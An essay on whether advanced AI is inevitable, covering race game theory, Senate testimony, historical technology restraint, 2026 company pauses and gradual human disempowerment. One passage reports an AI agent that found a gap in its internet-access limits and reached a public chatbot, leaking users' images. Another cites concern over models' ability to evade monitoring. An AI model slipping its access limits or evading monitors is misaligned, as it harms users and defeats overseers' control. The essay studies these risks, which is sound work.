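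Restraint requires more trust as the number of laboratories grows. It also requires more as the prize for racing alone grows, until no amount of trust is enough. Suppose there are five laboratories, and a single racer leaves those that hold back with nothing. If a laboratory gives each of the other four an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6 per cent. That is just below the two thirds it needs to justify holding back when the prize for racing alone is 3.

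The two kinds of inevitability need different remedies. In the stag hunt, reassurance can be enough, because each laboratory will want to stop if inspectors can show it that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would only learn from the same inspections that it had a chance to win, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 1.5 on any laboratory that races would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3.5 and the payoff when both race from 2 to 0.5. Holding back would then be better whenever *p* was above one half. With a penalty of more than 2, holding back would be better whatever the other laboratory did.

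It is hard to tell which game real laboratories are in, because a laboratory that holds back alone gains nothing in either. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, but that explanation fits both games. A better test is whether a competitor also stops when it learns that its rival has. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found documents showing that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Fear of Germany had started the work, but by then the American government had spent heavily, was still fighting Japan and wanted the bomb for its own sake, so it had more to gain from racing alone than from mutual restraint.

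The payoffs also depend partly on belief, because no laboratory has won the race yet. A laboratory that expects the winner to dominate the world permanently will put a much higher value on racing while others hold back than one that expects its rivals to catch up in six months. The same expectation removes another reason for restraint. Laboratories that compete over many releases can punish a rival that breaks an understanding, which can make holding back worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, but they cannot do this if one release will decide the race. A race that seems to follow from incentives may therefore still depend on a forecast of how much the winner will gain.

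### Senate hearings, manifestos and forecasts

The fullest evidence on lawmakers comes from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, worked through 15 hours of testimony, marked passages that were mostly about three lines long and grouped them into themes. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the national interest by building it. (She gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, with ten of the sixteen from the technology industry.)

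William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI as unrealistic. Blumenthal's other actions do not fit this well. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced general-purpose models. He doubted that a pause would happen but still wanted a law with some force. Congress did not pass the proposal. Leach's method cannot show whether belief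 in inevitability, lobbying or ordinary deadlock stopped it, because the method records what people said, not why they voted as they did.

Blumenthal's forecast about the pause was correct, but he led the subcommittee that would have had to consider such a law, so he was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would do. Senators face the same stag hunt as the laboratories. If enough of them doubt that a measure can pass, few will spend time on it, and it will fail even if most would have voted for it.

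At the hearings, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the call for a pause, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire US stock market. A company that expected even a small fraction of this amount would see itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

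Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos by writers who agree on very little. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote another, praising technology and free markets. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised people now. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, which social values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much it leaves to human choice.

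They found that all three manifestos treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy, whether that is a global "off switch", unregulated markets or resistance by communities. They call this a shared determinism. The label is too strong. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die unless he stops smoking is not a fatalist, and the manifestos likewise assume that people could change the course of AI if enough of them acted, which is what it means for humans to have control over it.

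The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes its forecast in the hope that people will prove it wrong. But such a warning can have the opposite effect if readers conclude that the dangerous technology is possible and that they should build it first.

One text from each camp is a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They also cite a study closer to government decisions, in which Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The study found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though they planned for it in different ways. Governments with such different politics may have agreed because they copied the idea from each other or because they were all observing the same technology.

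In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine where the confidence comes from. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or that anyone can know. Their analysis is historical and conceptual, so it does not measure anyone's influence. They begin with the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument. He reasoned that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain.

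Fisher and Severini also show how a belief can seem to gain independent support. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than the bolder arguments for inevitability. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, and only 31 per cent of the people asked in the more recent survey replied. People who already took human-level AI seriously were more likely to answer, and their opinions then reached policymakers as the view of the experts.

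Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. This fits the stag hunt. But competitors can race without believing in inevitability. A company that gives human-level AI a one in ten chance may still spend billions on it if the prize is large enough, and so may one that only expects good profits from better software. Doubt about inevitability would therefore remove only some of the pressure to race.

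### Recruiting for an inevitable cause

It seems odd that people who call AI inevitable work so hard to bring it about. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that technology leaders call AI inevitable to raise money for computing power, data and energy, and that without it AI would be less inevitable than they say. Leach finds a similar tension in the Senate hearings, where industry representatives described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules might halt its progress. Drago raised the same objection to Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's appeal for engineers.

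The usual reply is that effort can change the date. Karl Marx thought capitalism was bound to give way to another kind of society, but he wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society which understood this could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Someone who expects AI to cure diseases can consistently believe it will arrive by 2045 at the latest and work to have it by 2035, because many people would die in the ten years between. Effort can also change who builds it. Dally told the senators that the United States should preserve its lead, and a person can consistently think that strict American rules would stop American companies but not the technology.

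These replies remove the contradiction but give no reason to hurry. As jodi7768 points out, death is inevitable too, and people try to postpone it. The post separates three easily confused claims: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should, and that everyone should speed it up. If effort can bring AI forward by ten years, opposing effort can presumably delay it, and people who expect AI to do harm have as much reason to delay it as others have to hasten it. Whether to hasten AI depends on whether it would be good, and inevitability does not show that it would be.

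Many people who oppose regulation rely on the second claim alone. Dotson describes "permissionless innovation", which the policy writer Adam Thierer defined in 2014 as allowing new technologies by default unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. A senator could accept this and still think Congress was able to stop AI, so lawmakers' decision not to regulate doesn't show that they think they have no choice.

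Recruiting people to build AI can be consistent with believing that AI is inevitable. Opponents of the Stoics, who believed in fate, argued that a sick man need not call a doctor, since he was fated either to recover or not. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that the man might be fated to recover by calling the doctor. In the same way, AI may be inevitable because engineers will predictably accept the jobs and investors will predictably provide the money. But this reply gives up hard determinism, because if AI arrives only because engineers accept the jobs, enough refusals would prevent it.

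### A belief with effects can still be true

Investors may profit from the belief that AI is inevitable, and it may excuse senators from difficult work, but that does not make it false. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described a related criticism, that talk of human-level AI as simply "coming" deprives citizens of the agency to imagine something else. He replied that people who want to shape history should not work from "a naive model of what's possible", because they will waste their effort where equally strong competitive pressure opposes it.

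His point applies to much of the work on belief in inevitability. Leach calls the ideas she found "(mis)understandings", but her analysis of the testimony cannot show that they are mistaken. She relies for that on critics who argue that the technology will never do what its makers promise, and their claim is itself a confident forecast. The belief may be a result of events as well as a cause of them. In 2023 Russell and many other experts signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. The leading companies carried on, which gave observers some reason to think that AI was hard to stop.

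Despite Dafoe's objection, the belief can still do harm, as can the opposite mistake. If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, persuading one laboratory to stop will achieve little, and campaigners would do better to demand penalties that apply to every competitor. If the companies are in a stag hunt, they can hold back once they trust each other enough, and each confident announcement that nobody will do so makes restraint less likely.

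## What past and present restraint shows about human control

If hard determinism is true, attempts to stop or redirect a technology should fail however many people support them. Governments, scientists and companies have made many such attempts. Some people tried to prevent a technology from appearing, while others tried only to influence when it appeared, what form it took or who could use it. Efforts to restrain a technology can fail in one of these ways and succeed in another. Nobody prevented the atomic bomb, for example, but most of the countries that considered building one do not have one.

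Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Evidence that people have changed a technology's timing, form or users therefore does not refute their claim. It does count against hard determinism, which holds that people cannot control those things either.

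### Seven historical cases

Six of the cases below are attempts to hold a technology back. In the seventh, renewable energy, governments promoted an alternative instead.

| Case | Outcome | How long restraint lasted | Substitutes | How quickly adopters gained | Could others detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Very few new reactors, though most old ones kept running | About 35 years without a construction start, to 2013 | Coal, gas, hydropower | Slowly, over decades | Easily |
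| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Treaty in force since 1970 | Protection by an ally | Quickly, after years of work | Often, but not always |
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth | About 30 years so far | Fertility treatment, for most parents | After a generation or more | Only in part |
| Recombinant DNA | Research resumed under safety rules | About seven months, then rules that loosened | Few | Within several years | Only in part |
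| Encryption exports | Strong encryption spread worldwide | Until 2000 | Foreign software | At once | Hardly ever |
| British machinery exports | Machines spread to Europe and America | About 70 years in law | Hand work, which was much slower | Within a few years | Crates yes, knowledge no |
| Renewable energy | Cheap solar and wind power | Nobody had to abstain | Coal and gas | Slowly at first | Did not matter |

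Similarly wealthy countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. Barnett and colleagues reply that such choices are easy when other fuels do the same job for nearly the same price. The American case supports them, because cost limited nuclear power there at least as much as public opposition did. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as reactors became more expensive to build and demand for electricity grew more slowly. When demand recovered, so did interest in nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft, which needed electricity for its data centres, agreed to buy twenty years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island if the owner restarted it.

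Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test because no other weapon is nearly as powerful, and they point out that many countries built them. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and more than sixty years later nine do. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. South Korea and Taiwan, each with a hostile neighbour, gave up their programmes under American pressure. American protection partly made up for the lack of a bomb, though a future president could withdraw it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Diplomacy has therefore done a great deal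 to determine which countries have nuclear weapons, though it did nothing to prevent their invention.

Human cloning is the one technology in the table that has not appeared. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018, so the obstacle is probably no longer only technical. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites human cloning and genetic modification as technologies that countries barely pursue, even though they have no explicit agreement and might become more competitive by pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but add that one generation of abstaining is weak evidence because a country would wait decades, if not centuries, for any advantage. Both points are fair. Detection is also less reliable than the absence of known cases suggests. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He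 Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a court sent him to prison, but the world learned of the experiment largely because he wanted to publicise it.

The pause on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, was much shorter. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Scientists broadly complied. Most depended on public grants, they knew each other, and no company was yet selling anything made this way. Competition later put the rules under strain. In 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the gene for insulin,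 had used a carrier molecule before the authorities approved it. A company had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, so the pause cannot have delayed the field much. It had more effect on how laboratories work, because they adopted containment rules that are still influential.

Two attempts to keep knowledge inside one country did worse. Britain banned the export of cotton machinery from 1774 and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, sailed to America having memorized the designs, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. That was 19 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in Derbyshire. Both the ban and America's shortage of capital and skilled mechanics may have contributed to the delay. Parliament repealed the last of these laws in 1843.

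The American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. In the 1990s it also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, for which officials would hold spare keys. Barnett and colleagues mention the prosecution of developers, but the government investigated the best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters had published his program as a printed book, which people abroad could buy and scan. The controls still weakened the encryption that ordinary users abroad received. American companies sold them browsers with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities, while customers at home could have 128-bit keys, which allow 2⁸⁸ times as many. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened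 export versions and that attackers could exploit this, so the failed restriction was still affecting the technology fifteen years after it was relaxed.

A small group can sometimes keep knowledge secret for long enough to matter. Grace mentions Leo Szilard, who persuaded fellow physicists to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. One of these results was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, but such secrecy needed to last only a few years.

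The speed of gain and the chance of detection work together. Suppose a party to an agreement would gain *G* by cheating unnoticed and lose *L* if the others caught it, and that they would catch it with probability *q*. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − q)G > qL

so the agreement holds only if *q* is above G/(G + L). If the possible gain equals the possible loss, the others must catch more than half of all breaches. If the gain is nine times the loss, they must catch more than nine in ten. Inspectors can hardly miss a power reactor, so a modest penalty is enough to prevent one. Nobody could watch every floppy disk that left the United States in 1995, and no realistic penalty would have made up for that.

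### Promoting an alternative

Governments can speed up a safer technology instead of forbidding a dangerous one. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term differential technological development for the general idea of speeding up protective technologies, slowing down hazardous ones, or both, so that the protection arrives first. Suppose a new tool for attacking computers is due in 2030 and the defence against it in 2033. If people delay the tool by one year and bring the defence forward by two, both inventions still appear, but there are no longer three years without protection. Even someone who believes that every useful invention will eventually arrive therefore has a strong reason to influence the order.

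Drago uses renewable energy as his main example. Solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal when governments began to support it. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the resulting demand. Prices fell so far that solar power now competes without government support in much of the world. Renewable sources produced about a third of all electricity in 2024. Drago puts the share at close to half, which is roughly true of generating capacity, but capacity overstates production because solar panels produce nothing at night.

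Solar subsidies didn't need a treaty to prevent cheating, because a country that refused to pay for them could still buy the cheaper panels later. But subsidizing a new technology doesn't eliminate the old one. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for energy had grown faster than the alternatives. If the old technology is dangerous enough, adding an alternative may not help.

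Drago also cites the American space programme, in which the government developed rockets and bought early computer chips well before any market would have paid for them. This is good evidence that political decisions can change the order in which technologies are invented, but weaker evidence that governments can escape competitive pressure, because the United States was trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

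### Whether restraint works only when little is at stake

Barnett and colleagues explain successful restraint by arguing that people give up only what they can easily do without. Many of the cases in Maas's *Paths Untaken* fit this explanation. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the military had no target that required it. The United States abandoned a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit after communications satellites had begun to do the job better. It also dropped nuclear-powered aircraft when missiles could already reach the Soviet Union. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range are at least as good an explanation.

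Other delays are poor evidence that people can control technology on purpose, because nobody planned them. According to Verfassungsblog, people in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Sawmills pay quickly, and the Dutch had been cutting ships' timber with windmills since the 1590s. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although it required no new science. These delays do suggest that the economic pressure to adopt a profitable machine can be weaker than determinists assume.

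Grace argues for the same conclusion from medicine. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Saving lives is a large benefit, but not one that lets a country overtake another. Penicillin went into mass production during the Second World War, when armies needed it, as Dafoe's theory of competition would predict.

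Grace also identifies a habit of treating any pressure above zero as irresistible and any delay that isn't permanent as worthless. She adds that danger reduces the incentive to build a system. A company that expected an AI system to destroy the world would gain nothing by building it, so no economic force would push it to do so. This argument holds only if the builders expect that outcome. A company that puts the risk at 5 per cent, and thinks a rival will go ahead anyway, may still expect to gain a great deal.

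Drago complains that determinists decide only afterwards which technologies were decisive, and their answer about low stakes is open to the same complaint. Researchers could avoid the problem by judging the stakes from what people believed before they knew the outcome, using sources such as military estimates, budgets, sales forecasts and patent applications. The people who rate these documents should not know which technologies were built. Researchers would also have to record in advance which substitutes existed, because otherwise a determinist can always find one later.

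Determinists would then have to name a threshold and a deadline. They might predict that nearly all the technologies in the top fifth for expected advantage appeared within twenty years of becoming feasible. Out of 200 technologies, 40 would be in that group. The answer about low stakes would pass this test if 38 of them had appeared on time and fail if 15 had not.

Nobody has yet established how often attempts to restrain a technology succeed. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much more analysis. Even a perfect version of his list could not provide a success rate on its own, because he selected cases of restraint, and a rate also requires the cases where restraint failed. But he also argues that the historical record underrepresents successful restraint, because people remember weapons that armies used better than plans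 that committees rejected, and historians who find a rejected plan tend to assume that it would never have worked.

South Korea and Taiwan come closest to a fair test. Before they gave up pursuing a nuclear bomb, both governments had reasons to want one that were clear at the time. These cases are evidence that outside pressure can produce restraint even when the stakes are high, at least where a powerful ally applies it and offers something in return. AI may be harder to restrain. Maas noted in 2022 that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing on the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were missing or weaker for AI. The first two conditions are still missing or weaker, since several companies develop AI and sell each stage of their progress to millions of customers.

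### What AI companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it considered the model so capable at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

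The restriction therefore lasted about two months. It affected who could use the technology and the form in which the public got it. It also gave defenders a head start, which is a small-scale example of differential technological development. Whether two months was enough depends on how quickly the organisations could repair what they found.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a series of safety incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In one incident, an AI agent found a gap in the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

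On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said the delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety work, and that it might extend the delay in January.

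Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, which is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish restraint. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and investors may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, and he wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic may think it cannot wait that long while its rivals remain free to continue.

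In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's example can still spread. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he admits that Anthropic has most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals both to adopt its safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

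### Limits that remain proposals

Most of the year's other events changed what people said they would accept but have not yet changed what companies build. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, rules on pace set by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) notes that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, and suspects that slower progress would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

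Such public agreement carried a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

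The lawsuit's claims are unproven, and a court may reject them. But the case points to a part of the race that comes from law rather than technology. Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, usually for the good reason that customers would pay more. If it also deters laboratories from agreeing on safety limits, legislators could change the law.

At the end of September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord's voluntary terms include internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards, and that the government was considering making them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the message as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The accord may make development more careful,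 but it does not limit its speed.

In the similar Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A shared warning system could still make later restraint easier, because parties that report incidents to each other learn more about what the others are doing.

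On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards as their models crossed successive thresholds, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. 凤凰网 points out that the proposal includes no means of enforcement and does not mention a role for government. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Altman runs one of the few companies that could act on that concern.

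Limiting the ability of AI models requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from vast quantities of writing. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

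Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall ability:

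| OpenAI models compared | Loss after pretraining | Scores for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily evade such a limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger that models learn to behave in ways nobody intended. He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

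His objections concern the same weakness that defeated the encryption controls, which is that an agreement does little if a party can break it unnoticed. Kaplan's additional measures would make cheating harder, but they would still rely on companies' tests of their own models unless outsiders could repeat those tests. Neither company had adopted a common limit by 5 December.

That week, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Digg carried the news in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement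 from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

The companies limited who could see and use the results, but the research may continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defended a similar position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but not slower research, because a discovery may not stay in one country or a few laboratories. Slater's journey and Zimmermann's book support her argument. A short delay could still help if people use it to replace the weak codes.

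Public opinion has also moved towards restraint. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Public dislike, one of the conditions that Maas found weak for AI in 2022, is now much stronger. But human control over a trajectory requires people to act on what they want, and people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without committing to pay more for services or vote for a binding limit. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Because so few people have acted on this widespread view, AI's continued speed is weak evidence of what a mass campaign could do.

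## How advanced AI could weaken society's influence on technology

Campaigns against a technology usually succeed because someone depends on the people campaigning. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 ran the experiments themselves, and Italy's politicians, who depended on votes, closed the country's reactors after a referendum. If AI ran the experiments, wrote the software and generated most of the tax revenue, just as many people could oppose a technology just as strongly and have much less effect.

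Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, and because they run on human work and thought, so they break down if they neglect people too badly. Even a dictator has to keep his soldiers and tax collectors content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give people more influence than deliberate steering does, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

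In this scenario, each company or ministry replaces people with AI for its own reasons, often to keep up with rivals, and people lose whatever influence they had through those jobs. The scenario does not require a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

### Six channels of influence

Engineers can influence technology because companies need them to build it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. A company whose AI agents wrote its software could lose the same people without delaying its work. The agents might also refuse some work, but their developer could train them to accept it. Engineers' influence has always been unreliable, though. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons while it still employed tens of thousands of engineers.

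Consumers influence technology through what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and that people can spend mainly because they can earn. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods a year and households buy $70 billion of them. AI then raises output tenfold to $1 trillion, mostly in chips, data centres and power stations that companies sell to each other, while household spending doubles to $140 billion. People are better off, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, and an inventor looking for the biggest market will design for data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

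An economist could object that companies have human owners, and that a chip is worth money only because somebody eventually wants what it helps to produce. On that view, influence would pass from consumers to shareholders rather than disappear. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody would be in charge, but people who own no shares would still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues also expect owners to hand more of their decisions to AI, because markets may move too fast for owners to follow.

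Workers can influence technology by stopping production. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had this power partly because no AI could yet write a script that a studio would film. Such power may grow before it disappears. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. The thirty people left in the insurance company's back office could hold up every disputed claim by walking out, and a walkout might be easier for them to organise than it would have been for the original 200. They would lose this power once an AI agent could settle disputes.

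Voters influence technology through laws and public spending. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They compare a government that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its people. The evidence on oil is mixed. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, and Norway has stayed democratic despite having a lot of oil. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They pay less tax than workers and cannot strike, but politicians court them because they vote. Economic usefulness may help people win the vote more than it helps them keep it.

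Pensioners' votes count, however, only because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. Officials also influence technology directly. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety poor, and she held out against the company for more than a year. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A reviewer who receives an AI's finished assessment recommending approval has less opportunity to form such a doubt and will find it harder to defend. The AI might well notice the danger sooner than Kelsey did, but the reviewer has influence only if she can overrule the AI and sometimes does.

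Experts tell everyone else what a technology does and what could go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI decisions to become so complicated that people can review them only with the help of more AI. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A student who would need ten years to become a senior safety engineer may choose another career in 2027, even if no AI can do that job until 2040. The supply of experts could therefore shrink even if these expectations are wrong.

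Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. These figures measure how much people take part, not how much they can change. A board that sets a policy and leaves the details to software makes fewer decisions than before but may have just as much control. Conflicts and deliberate tests give better evidence because they show what happens when people want a different outcome.

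| Channel | A sign that it is weakening | A change that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
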